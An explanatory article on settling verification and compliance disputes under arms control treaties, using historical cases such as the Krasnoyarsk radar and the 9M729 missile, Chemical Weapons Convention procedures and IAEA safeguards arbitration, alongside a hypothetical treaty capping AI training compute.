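# Settling disputes over verification in arms control and technology treaties

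## What a verification disagreement is

States that limit weapons or technology by treaty usually agree on some way of checking one another, but they sometimes disagree about what the checks show. A verification disagreement is a dispute between treaty parties over facts, measurements, access or definitions on which a judgment of compliance depends. In a hypothetical case, a treaty forbids its parties to train AI models above a certain size, except for weather forecasting. State A says that a data centre in state B ran a prohibited training run last spring. B answers that the run was smaller than A thinks, and that in any case it produced a weather model.

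Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips carry out while the model trains. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, or an amount of chip capacity, above which a treaty duty applies. If the threshold in the invented treaty is 10²⁶ FLOP, A may put the run at three times that figure and B at half of it.

### From data to a finding

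A charge of breach takes three steps. Monitoring is gathering data, such as satellite pictures of the data centre, readings of its power supply or inspectors' notes. Verification is judging what those data show, in this case how large the run was and what the model was for. The third step is deciding whether that result complies with the treaty's rule or breaches it.

Writers on arms control do not use the same terms for these steps. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, uses "verification" for a political judgment on whether a party is complying, which combines the second and third steps. In *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London verification centre, the word covers the whole process from collecting information to judging compliance. According to the handbook's preface, the field has no governing body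 to rule on terms, and negotiators tend to adopt whatever wording will attract consensus. Lang (1995), an Austrian diplomat and law professor, comes closer to three separate steps in *Compliance with Disarmament Obligations*. He distinguishes the establishment of facts, the legal assessment and the consequences of a violation, and would use "verification" only for the first two.

Parties that agree at one step may still disagree at the next. A and B may accept the same power readings but calculate different totals of FLOP, or accept the same total but disagree about the weather exception. The last step also requires a yes-or-no answer based on evidence that comes in degrees. Lang points out that verification often yields an answer of "more or less", and asks at what point on that scale a state commits a breach for which it is internationally responsible. A run one per cent over the threshold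 still exceeds it, but A would have trouble persuading other parties to treat it like a run ten times too large.

If A and B have given the question to no third party, each of them takes all three steps for itself. Ifft describes this as the general principle behind arms control, and one that the United States has stressed. Under the main American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia, each side judged the other's compliance. The two sides discussed compliance questions in a consultative commission, a standing body of the treaty parties that decides only by agreement. Inspectors do not make the judgment themselves. They may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because the judgment may need information that nobody can see on the site. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, known as the CFE Treaty, worked in much the same way. National teams carried out the inspections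 and, as Lang notes, each state evaluated the data itself.

So A's finding of breach and B's finding of compliance can both stand indefinitely, and neither binds the other state. States also differ greatly in their means of judging compliance. Ifft asks how Bolivia could reach an informed view of technical activities alleged in Iran, and notes that many smaller states leave such conclusions to the treaty's council or inspectorate. A council can combine many national judgments into a collective one, though its members are still states.

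### Five kinds of disagreement

Behind the single charge that B broke the treaty there may be any of five disagreements, and they call for different kinds of decision-maker.

- Fact: A says the chips spent ninety days training one model, and B says they were serving ordinary customers.
- Meaning of a term: both accept what the model does, but A denies that a general model trained partly on weather data is a "weather model".
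- Measurement method: A works out the FLOP from the electricity the site drew and B from its software logs, and the two totals fall on opposite sides of the threshold.
- Access for inspectors: B lets the team into the building but covers the racks where A believes the run took place.
- Attribution to the state: B admits the run, but says that a foreign company renting the machines carried it out without the government's knowledge.

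Disagreements of fact have a long history in arms control. Ifft recalls that during the Cold War some people were too quick to interpret earthquakes as nuclear explosions and pipeline fires as attempts to blind satellites. He traces many other compliance issues to differing readings of treaty language, changes in technology or new developments. A dispute can also involve both the facts and the meaning of the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans agents "of types and quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so the same culture may be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. Determining purpose requires judging intention, which Ifft ranks as harder to judge than either the data or their interpretation. The negotiators of the 1996 nuclear test ban avoided this difficulty by prohibiting only the explosion, not the preparations for it. A compute threshold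 without exceptions also avoids it, since nobody needs to ask why B trained the model. If the rule exempts certain kinds of training run, purpose matters again.

States can narrow a disagreement about measurement by agreeing on the instrument beforehand. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to X-ray missile canisters. According to UNIDIR and VERTIC, the parties set the machine to a resolution high enough to identify the type of missile but too low to reveal its design. A treaty on computing power would similarly need a stated method of counting that both sides accept before either has a result to defend.

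A state that refuses access leaves the other four questions without evidence. The sharpest disputes over access arise from challenge inspections, which are inspections of a suspected site made at another party's request. The CFE Treaty let the inspected state shroud sensitive equipment, and even refuse a challenge inspection, if it gave all reasonable assurance that the area held none of the weapons the treaty limited. Lang counts these among the rights by which states protected their sovereignty and security. These rights also shift the dispute from what the site contained to whether the assurance was reasonable. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that where a treaty gives no right to refuse, other parties may treat a refusal as a violation in itself and as an implicit admission of guilt.

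Attribution depends heavily on how the treaty defines the duty. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. If the invented treaty had a similar duty, A could ask what B had done to stop its tenants, without having to prove that B's government ordered the run.

### When the quarrel becomes a dispute, and how states may settle it

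The standard definition of a dispute in international law comes from the Mavrommatis case of 1924. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, described a dispute as "a disagreement on a point of law or fact" and "a conflict of legal views or of interests between two persons". *The International Settlement of Disputes in the Biological Weapons Convention* (2022) applies this definition to arms control, where the "persons" are states. All five kinds of disagreement fit the definition, but it requires two sides. A suspicion that state A keeps to itself is not a dispute, but it becomes one when A accuses state B and B denies the charge.

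Treaty clauses on disputes tend to use a narrower phrase, "the interpretation or application" of the treaty. Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang (2018), in *The Dispute Settlement Mechanisms in Major Multilateral Treaties*, surveyed 236 treaties and classed provisions on compliance separately. They found a few clauses that cover both, including one in the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. They made this division to sort treaties, and it does not show that a charge of breach falls outside the word "application". Iran relied on that word when it accused the United States of breaching their 1955 Treaty of Amity, in a case on which the International Court of Justice (1996) gave judgment. Lang has a practical reason for keeping the two procedures apart, which is that each could obstruct the other if one state opened formal dispute settlement against a country while another called a challenge inspection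 there.

If a dispute is likely to endanger international peace, Article 33 of the UN Charter requires the states involved to first seek a solution by peaceful means, which it lists. The table orders these means by how much control the parties give up, which differs slightly from the Charter's order.

| Means | What the parties hand over | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Nothing: no third party takes part | Only if they conclude a binding agreement |
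| Mediation | A third party helps them to reach their own settlement | Only if they conclude a binding agreement |
| Enquiry | A third party establishes the facts | Not unless they agree that it will |
| Conciliation | A third party examines the dispute and recommends terms | No |
| Arbitration | A tribunal decides, though the parties can choose its members and its task | Yes |
| Judicial settlement | A standing court decides under its own statute and procedure | Yes |

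The Charter adds regional agencies or arrangements, whose place in the order depends on their own rules, and "other peaceful means" of the parties' choice. These other means include expert determination, in which a specialist instead of a court decides a defined technical question. The decision is binding if the parties agreed in advance that it would be. A and B could use expert determination for the count of FLOP and decide on the weather exception themselves.

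### The rule of consent

A cannot make B move down that table. ELAC (2023), an Oxford institute for the ethics and law of armed conflict, explains that no court or tribunal can take up a dispute between states unless all of them have validly consented. A domestic court, by contrast, has compulsory jurisdiction over the people and companies in its territory. *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Zoričič* (International Court of Justice, 1950) derives the consent rule from the sovereign equality of states.

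The classic illustration is a dispute between Finland and Russia over Eastern Carelia, a Russian province on the Finnish border. According to Burton (2019), the Council of the League of Nations could not start its own procedures without Russia's consent, so Finland proposed that the Council ask the Permanent Court for a non-binding advisory opinion. The Court declined in 1923 because answering would be "substantially equivalent to deciding the dispute between the parties". *Separate Opinion by Judge Azevedo* quotes those words with admiration.

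Lawyers still disagree about how far that reasoning applies. Burton would let the Court decide whether to accept such requests rather than require it to reject them, and *Advisory Opinions of the International Court of Justice in Respect of Disputes* argues that the Court should abandon the doctrine altogether. Both arguments concern advisory opinions, and A still needs B's consent to obtain a judgment or award that binds B.

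States can give that consent before or after a dispute begins. A special agreement, or *compromis*, is a treaty by which states submit one existing dispute to a court or tribunal and set the terms. A compromissory clause is a treaty article that accepts in advance a means of settling future disputes under that treaty. For example, Article XXI(2) of the Treaty of Amity sent any dispute over the treaty "not satisfactorily adjusted by diplomacy" to the International Court of Justice, unless the two states agreed on some other peaceful means. A state can also accept that court's jurisdiction by a unilateral declaration, as a handbook from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) explains.

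The two instruments have very different value to A because B consents to them at different times. B can refuse a special agreement once a dispute has arisen, when it knows how strong A's case is. B may have consented to a compromissory clause years earlier, when neither state knew which of them would be accused.

Kedgley Laidlaw and Kang call a clause compulsory only if one party can start the procedure without fresh consent from the other, and they warn that the verb doesn't reliably show whether a clause is compulsory. A 1985 convention against apartheid in sports provides that disputes "shall be brought before" the International Court of Justice, but requires the mutual consent of the disputing states. A 1956 convention on road haulage uses "may", yet lets any one party bring the case. A compulsory procedure also doesn't always end in a binding result. Under a 2003 agreement on the Asian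 highway network, one state can force another into conciliation, but the conciliators can only make recommendations.

Suppose B consents, by either route. In a special agreement, the task clause states the questions the tribunal must answer, and the applicable law is the set of rules it must use to answer them. A tribunal or expert that answers a question the parties did not ask, or uses rules they did not give it, commits an excess of mandate, which gives the losing state a ground for rejecting the result. Interim measures are orders that preserve the parties' rights or the evidence until the final decision. A would want one at once if B's software logs were due for deletion. The standard of proof is how sure the tribunal must be before it finds a fact, such as that the run passed 10²⁶ FLOP. If B withholds the logs, the tribunal may draw an adverse inference, meaning it treats the refusal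 as a reason to find against B.

States have long used arrangements of this sort to settle disputes over territory. In the boundary model, states use arbitration or adjudication to fix a land or maritime line between them, so the tribunal decides about a place on the map. A and B would instead be asking their tribunal about a computation that finished months ago.

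## Consultative commissions and treaty councils

The United States and the Soviet Union created a consultative commission under each major treaty on their nuclear weapons, and discussed compliance questions there in private. They never took one of these questions to a tribunal. Their treaties provided for no court, and neither government wanted even a mediator. *Legal Aspects of Bilateral Arms Control Treaties* (Graham and Ifft, 1991), written by two American arms control officials, gives two reasons: the questions touched each country's national security, and a state that proved its charge to outsiders might reveal how its intelligence services had gathered the evidence.

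### How a consultative commission works

The first was the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). It dealt mainly with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many staff as it thought necessary. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session on reasonable notice.

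The *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* consist of nine short rules. The two commissioners took turns presiding. They were to tell each other their topics in advance "when possible", but either could raise any matter within the commission's competence during a meeting. They could also write to each other between sessions. Each side could bring experts, and the commission could set up working groups. It recorded results only "if necessary", in English and Russian. The proceedings were private, and the commission could publish nothing unless both commissioners expressly agreed.

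The commission's rules included no voting procedure, since a body of two can decide only if both agree. Neither commissioner could compel the other to answer, and Article XIII of the ABM Treaty left each side to supply information "on a voluntary basis". A government that could not settle a dispute in the commission could raise it through ambassadors or heads of state and, as a last resort, leave the treaty.

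Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, report that most questions were technical and that the commissions dealt with them through an explanation or a change of procedure. Privacy probably helped, because a state can more easily correct its conduct without admitting a violation when discussions are private. According to Graham and Ifft, that was usually the best one could expect from a state in breach.

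Bilateral talks can also settle in advance how large an excess to tolerate. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, but even a device's designers cannot predict its yield exactly. Some months after signing, the two sides agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. Graham and Ifft would prefer to keep such loose wording out of arms treaties, but they report that it never caused a problem in this case. States A and B could agree on a similar margin for training runs that end slightly above their threshold.

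The SCC's record was mixed. Graham and Ifft credit it with resolving a number of disputes in its early years but find it less effective in the 1980s. Antonia Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force who had access to the commission's classified minutes, is harsher in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* (Chayes 2006). She found "little cooperation and much finger pointing" in the Reagan years, though she thinks the continuing conversation, however stilted, was probably the most valuable thing the SCC provided. The two sides still signed two "common understandings" at the two-month spring session of 1985, one relating to the ABM Treaty and one to the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war (Los Angeles Times, *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'*).

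Later treaties set up commissions on the same model. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 created the Special Verification Commission, which either party could call into session. START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, had a Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START, its 2010 successor, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission.

The treaties these bodies served are no longer in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. The New START commission, which could not meet without both countries, last met in October 2021. Russia called off a session planned for Cairo in November 2022, and the US State Department then reported to Congress that Russia had violated its obligation to convene the commission. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's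 *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's limits in place for longer, but the United States declined, as the Russian daily Kommersant recalled in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported that in October 2026 the Kremlin was calling for urgent talks, and that President Trump said he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament at a possible meeting with the Russian and Chinese presidents the following month.

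### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty barred both countries from defending their whole territory against missiles. It therefore allowed them to build large early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could track incoming warheads overhead and guide interceptors towards them. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, far from the border and pointing inward. American officials raised the matter in the SCC in 1983, and the Reagan administration formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty in 1984.

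The Soviet side answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The treaty exempted radars of that kind but, as Graham and Ifft point out, gave no criteria for telling them apart from early-warning radars. Soviet officials also proposed a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk. They complained in turn about new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. Podvig and Woolf see some technical merit in that complaint, but Moscow never managed to get the American complaint dropped in exchange for dropping its own.

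Three members of the US Congress visited the site in 1987 and concluded that the radar's position and direction conflicted with the treaty, though they largely agreed that it would be unsuitable for directing a missile defence. They also doubted its usefulness for tracking objects in space, and the Soviet representatives had to concede in the SCC that it was poorly suited to the task. The Soviet Union offered to freeze construction or turn the radar to another purpose. The United States insisted that the radar be dismantled, and eventually declared that it would sign no more agreements on strategic arms until the matter was resolved. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in a letter to President Bush to dismantle it. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, then told the Supreme Soviet that the radar had violated the treaty, which Graham and Ifft call "a most unusual reversal".

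The obstacle to a settlement was political. Both governments knew where the radar stood and which way it faced, and the Soviet claim about its purpose was weak. Podvig and Woolf write that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience, and that the radar could not have contributed meaningfully to the country's defence. But the dispute was useful to the US administration, which had just announced its Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a national missile defence that was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty. Evidence of a Soviet breach helped the administration answer the plan's critics. The Soviet leadership conceded when a new treaty on strategic arms mattered more to it than avoiding an admission of the breach. The SCC helped the two sides reach a common understanding of the complaint, but they settled the dispute outside it.

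Twenty years later the two countries avoided a dispute over an arguably more serious departure from a treaty. START prohibited a party from adding warheads to an existing type of missile and required a new type to differ substantially from the old ones. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new missile, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf consider the two missiles essentially identical and think this would normally have counted as a violation, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. The United States apparently decided not to press the point. The START commission instead agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the front of the RS-24's container so that inspectors could tell the two missiles apart.

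### The 9M729 missile

No such arrangement saved the INF Treaty. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft. A party could test a ship- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land, as long as it never put the same missile on a mobile launcher.

The United States accused Russia of using this permission as cover. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the US Director of National Intelligence said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown a missile called the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. He said the two sets of tests together gave Russia a banned weapon. Podvig and Woolf report that Russia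 apparently denied that the missile in the long-range tests was the 9M729. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that the 9M729 had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range launch in September 2017.

The central question was therefore one of fact, and it was harder to answer than any question about the Krasnoyarsk radar. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its definition of a cruise missile's range was rather vague. The United States held the evidence, and Podvig and Woolf write that it shared this with some NATO allies but never released it to Russia or the public. The State Department maintained that it had given Russia plenty of information, including the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Both accounts may be right, if the United States gave Russia its conclusions but not the data behind them.

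The two governments also made little use of the Special Verification Commission. American officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014, but asked for a commission meeting only in October 2016. The commission had not met since 2003, as Reif (2016) noted in *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute*. When it met that November, each side set out its concerns, but neither changed its position. Russia objected, among other things, that the United States could convert its missile-defence launchers in Romania to fire cruise missiles. A second session in December 2017 produced a joint statement of support for the treaty. The following month, an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) urged the two governments to use the commission to test Russia's claim about the missile's range. When the White House (2019) announced that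 the United States was leaving the treaty, it cited "more than 30 meetings" over nearly six years, but the Congressional Research Service mentions only two commission sessions in that period.

On 15 January 2019, according to press reports, Russian diplomats offered to show the missile to the Americans and demonstrate that it could not fly a prohibited distance. In exchange, they wanted a demonstration that the launchers in Romania could not fire such missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. On 23 January Russia went ahead and displayed the 9M729's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. Russian officers said the canister was longer than an earlier missile's only because it held a bigger warhead and guidance system. No US or other NATO officials attended, and American officials objected that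 a stationary canister could not show how far the missile flew. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended six months later.

The American objection to the display was sound, so part of the obstacle was technical. A joint study of the missile's engine and fuel load might have narrowed the disagreement, but the two governments never designed one. The Obama administration apparently wanted Russia to admit the violation before discussing how to correct it. Russia had expressed reservations about the treaty before. When President Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, he also cited China's absence from the treaty. By then a better test of the missile's range would probably not have kept either country in it.

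### Requests and inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A treaty with many parties can let states that are not in the quarrel take part in the decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and an Executive Council of 41 member states. Article IX gives a party that suspects another several ways to pursue the matter:

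1. It can ask the other state directly, which must reply within ten days with enough information to answer the doubt.
2. It can ask through the Council. The Council has 24 hours to forward the request, the accused state has ten days to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass the answer on. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can have the OPCW's director-general assemble a group of experts to report on the facts. The requesting state can also call for a special session of the Council, which may recommend measures.
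3. If doubts remain 60 days after its request to the Council, it can ask for a special session of the conference of all the parties.
4. It can request a challenge inspection of any place in the other state's territory or under its control. The convention encourages parties to seek clarification first, but does not require it.

The rules for challenge inspections are designed to make them hard to block. The inspected state may learn where the inspectors are going as little as twelve hours before they reach its point of entry. The Council can stop the inspection only by a vote of three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) within twelve hours of receiving the request. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The only permitted grounds are that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. The 1996 nuclear test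 ban, which is not in force, instead requires 30 of its council's 51 members to approve an inspection before it can start.

The inspected state must let the team in, though it may protect sensitive equipment through a procedure called managed access. The inspectors report what they find, and the Council considers whether anyone has broken the convention and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. The Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds vote of all its members, so it can reach a finding that the accused state rejects.

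No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost three decades. Antonia Chayes suggests that the United States weakened confidence in the system early on. It had championed intrusive inspection in the 1980s, but when the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it attached 28 conditions, including one that claimed a right to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. The United States had not used this claimed right by the time she wrote, but she thought the example invited other states to claim it too. Requesting an inspection is also risky, because the accused state may look innocent if inspectors arrive too late or go to the wrong building.

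States have used the milder steps, which can oblige a state to reply by a deadline but do little to ensure the quality of the reply. In October 2021, 45 parties put questions to Russia under Article IX about the nerve-agent poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the ten days and asked questions of its own, but the parties remained as divided as before.

### Consultation and complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention

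The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate or council. The parties promise in Article V to consult one another about problems, and later review conferences added a formal consultative meeting that any party can request. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council and should supply all possible evidence.

Cuba was the first to call such a meeting, in 1997. It accused the United States of releasing *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect, from an aircraft that flew over the island in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had only released smoke to make his plane visible to a Cuban airliner. The parties met in Geneva that August under a British chairman, Ian Soutar, and several governments later sent in their own assessments. In December Soutar reported that they could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because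 the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed.

Russia called the second meeting in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine that had received American funding. It alleged that Ukraine and the United States were running a military biological programme, which both denied. The parties met for a week in September without reaching consensus. Russia then became the first state to use Article VI, asking the Security Council to set up a commission of all fifteen of its members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal failed because it needed nine votes in favour. Even with nine, a veto by any of the three permanent members that opposed it would have blocked it.

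Inspectors might have narrowed the factual dispute over Cuba's accusation if they had reached the fields soon enough. But the convention gave nobody the job of collecting samples, and the meeting on the accusation took place ten months after the flight. In 2022 the Security Council had the power to order an inquiry, but the accuser and one of the accused could each veto it. Article VI is therefore little threat to a permanent member or to any state that can count on a permanent member's support.

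### Settling disputes or punishing violations

Chayes and Chayes argued in *From Law Enforcement to Dispute Settlement* (1990) that governments should treat a compliance problem as a dispute to be settled between parties who still want the treaty, rather than use verification mainly to catch and punish violators. They developed this reasoning in *On compliance* (1993), starting from the assumption that states generally mean to keep their agreements. In their view, most lapses come from unclear wording, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances, which threats do little to fix.

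The American and Soviet record gives them considerable support. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere also prohibited any explosion that spread radioactive "debris" beyond the testing country's borders. In English the word included gas, but the parties took the Russian word to mean only particles. The mismatch, which Graham and Ifft blame on carelessness, led to years of accusations and denials that punishment would not have resolved.

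Other cases fit less well. In negotiating the SALT II treaty of 1979, which neither side ratified, the United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from encrypting the radio signals its missiles sent during tests. The Soviet Union refused, so the negotiators settled for banning encryption that "impedes verification", without agreeing on what counted as impeding it. The Soviet Union then encrypted more and denied that this impeded verification. And if the American account of the 9M729 is right, Russia arranged its tests to hide what it was building. More patient discussion does not help much if one side is using it to buy time.

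Advocates of enforcement begin their argument with such cases. *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, quotes the strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 prediction that discovery alone will not deter a violator, who has to fear losing more from the victim's reaction than the violation gains. The paper complains that Washington had not reacted effectively to Soviet violations since then. Dai, a political scientist who studies treaty regimes, cites work by George Downs and colleagues on the same point. They found that states kept some American and Soviet arms agreements partly because they expected punishment for any dramatic breach, although the treaties had no formal enforcement provisions.

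The Krasnoyarsk case supports both camps. The parties discussed the radar for six years, and the Soviet Union gave in once the United States had made its next treaty conditional on resolving the dispute. This pressure worked only because the Soviet leadership wanted the treaty.

Podvig and Woolf similarly conclude that the outcome of a compliance dispute depends mainly on whether the parties are committed to arms control as a way of protecting their security. Shared facts, precise treaty language and a working technical forum give political leaders more options, but do not determine which one they choose. This conclusion rests on three cases. Podvig and Woolf acknowledge that they left out complaints brought by Moscow, though they expect the same conclusions to hold there. The contrast between the red box and the 9M729 is still hard to explain on technical grounds alone. Graham and Ifft warn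 that a complaint left unresolved for years damages the whole treaty. They recommend moving a question to a higher level if the commission cannot resolve it in a reasonable time, though this also assumes that officials at that level want an answer.

A body that decides only by consent also cannot find against a member that objects, and better diplomacy cannot change this. Neither the SCC nor the Special Verification Commission could have declared the Soviet Union or Russia in breach, and a consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention cannot declare a state in breach if that state objects. The rule can harm innocent states too, because the commission cannot clear them if another member objects.

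A council that decides by vote can act without the accused state's consent. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to condemn Syria for using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators had attributed three attacks to Syria's air force, a finding Syria rejected. Russia, China and Iran voted against.

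## Consent to courts and arbitration in weapons treaties

Syria had no court where it could contest the OPCW Council's vote against it. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, so Syria could not have sued the organisation there. Several weapons treaties have an article on settling disputes, and some of these articles mention the Court or an arbitral tribunal. For a state that wants a binding decision, the value of such an article depends on what it allows the state to do when the other side refuses to cooperate.

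### What one party can do alone

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, has no dispute clause. Its parties without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and each concludes its own safeguards agreement with the Agency. If one of these states is suspected of moving uranium or plutonium out of peaceful use, the dispute is therefore usually between that state and the Agency.

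The *1956 Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (IAEA, 1956), the Agency's founding treaty, has the strongest wording on courts. Article XVII provides that any dispute about the Statute that negotiation does not settle "shall be referred to the International Court of Justice", unless the parties agree on another method. This appears to let one member state sue another without the other's further consent. But the Statute mostly sets out what the Agency may do. The duties that a suspected state is likely to have broken are in the NPT and that state's safeguards agreement.

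The chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties are weaker on this point. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XIV Settlement of Disputes*, the parties to a dispute must consult, and may go to the Court only "by mutual consent". The Executive Council can offer its help, call on the parties to start a procedure of their own choice and recommend a time limit. Sims (1999) writes in *Article XII* that the negotiators added the time limit after "bitter experience of procrastination" in earlier disputes unrelated to chemical weapons. The test ban treaty repeats most of this wording in its Article VI. In its commentary *Article VI*, the Federation of American Scientists points out that neither the council nor the conference of the parties can impose a solution.

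Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, thinks the need for mutual consent probably makes the Chemical Weapons Convention's reference to the International Court of Justice redundant. Two states that both want a judgment can conclude a special agreement to go to the Court, whatever their treaty says. When she wrote, no party had taken a dispute under the convention to the Court, and neither of the convention's political bodies had asked it for an advisory opinion.

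| Instrument | What one party can do without the other's agreement | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Nothing, since the treaty has no dispute clause | Use the treaty itself to reach a court or tribunal |
| IAEA Statute, Article XVII | Take another member state to the International Court of Justice over the Statute, if negotiation fails | Sue the Agency there |
| Model safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153), paragraphs 19 to 22 | Start binding arbitration, whether the party is the state or the Agency | Arbitrate the Board's finding that it cannot verify non-diversion, or the measures that follow |
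| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XIV | Call for consultations and raise the dispute with the conference of the parties | Go to the Court |
| Test ban treaty (CTBT), Article VI; not in force | Call for consultations and raise the dispute with the conference of the parties | Go to the Court |

The last two treaties both add that their dispute article is without prejudice to their compliance procedures. According to the FAS commentary, this stops a state from using the dispute article to avoid or delay a request for clarification or an on-site inspection. Lang worried that a formal dispute procedure and a challenge inspection could obstruct each other, and this provision only keeps the dispute procedure from obstructing the inspection.

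The Biological Weapons Convention has no article specifically on dispute settlement. In the 1990s its parties were negotiating a protocol that would have included one, modelled on the article in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Sims found the draft article "largely uncontroversial". It extended the requirement of mutual agreement to every method involving a third party, so states had little reason to fear it. The negotiations collapsed in 2001.

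### The arbitration clause in nuclear safeguards

The only binding arbitration in the table comes from a model text that the IAEA's member states negotiated for safeguards agreements under the NPT. Its title is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), but specialists call it by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Four of its paragraphs deal with disagreements:

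- Paragraph 19 sets out what the Agency's Board of Governors, a body of member states, may do if it finds that the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons.
- Paragraph 20 commits the state and the Agency to consult about any question on the agreement's interpretation or application.
- Paragraph 21 lets the state put such a question to the Board, which must invite it to the discussion.
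- Paragraph 22 lets either side demand arbitration if negotiation or another agreed procedure fails.

The arbitration clause is hard to obstruct because neither the state nor the Agency can escape the procedure by refusing to take part. Each appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. If a seat is still empty after 30 days, the President of the International Court of Justice can fill it. Fisher and Mayhew (2023) confirm in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements* that the tribunal's decisions bind both sides.

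East Germany's version of the agreement, printed in its official gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), allows arbitration of any dispute "except a dispute with regard to a finding by the Board under Article 19". It also excludes disputes over any action the Board takes because of such a finding.

Under paragraph 19, the Board finds only that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It can make this finding without establishing that the state has built a weapon, or even that material is missing. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and may then report the state to the UN Security Council, cut off the Agency's assistance and suspend the state's rights as a member.

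North Korea's case shows how much the exception removes from arbitration. Inspections in 1992 revealed discrepancies in its declarations to the Agency. In 1993 it refused a special inspection, and the Agency reported the country to the Security Council. Specialists could have examined the discrepancies as a measurement question. But once the Board had found that it could not verify the declarations, neither North Korea nor the Agency could have had a tribunal review that finding.

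The negotiators deliberately excluded possible diversion from arbitration. Fisher and Mayhew report that paragraphs 20 and 21 caused no disagreement, but that there was an important debate about this exclusion. The Agency's secretariat proposed it, and the member states agreed because they did not want to weaken the Agency's own power to judge non-compliance. They also had a practical reason, since a state with something to hide could have started an arbitration to gain months of time.

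Because of this choice, an innocent state cannot get an independent ruling either. Fisher and Mayhew note that the Agency would probably be unable to verify non-diversion in a war zone that is too dangerous for inspectors. A government in that position could face a finding under paragraph 19 without having done anything wrong. Article XVII of the Statute wouldn't help it, because the Agency cannot be a party before the Court. The Board or the Agency's General Conference could request an advisory opinion with the UN General Assembly's authorisation, but the state could not force either of them to do so.

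By the end of 2021 the Agency was applying safeguards in 185 states and had reported six to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. Fisher and Mayhew found that nobody had ever used the arbitration clause of any safeguards agreement. In their view nobody could have used it in those six cases, because in each one the Agency had been unable to verify non-diversion.

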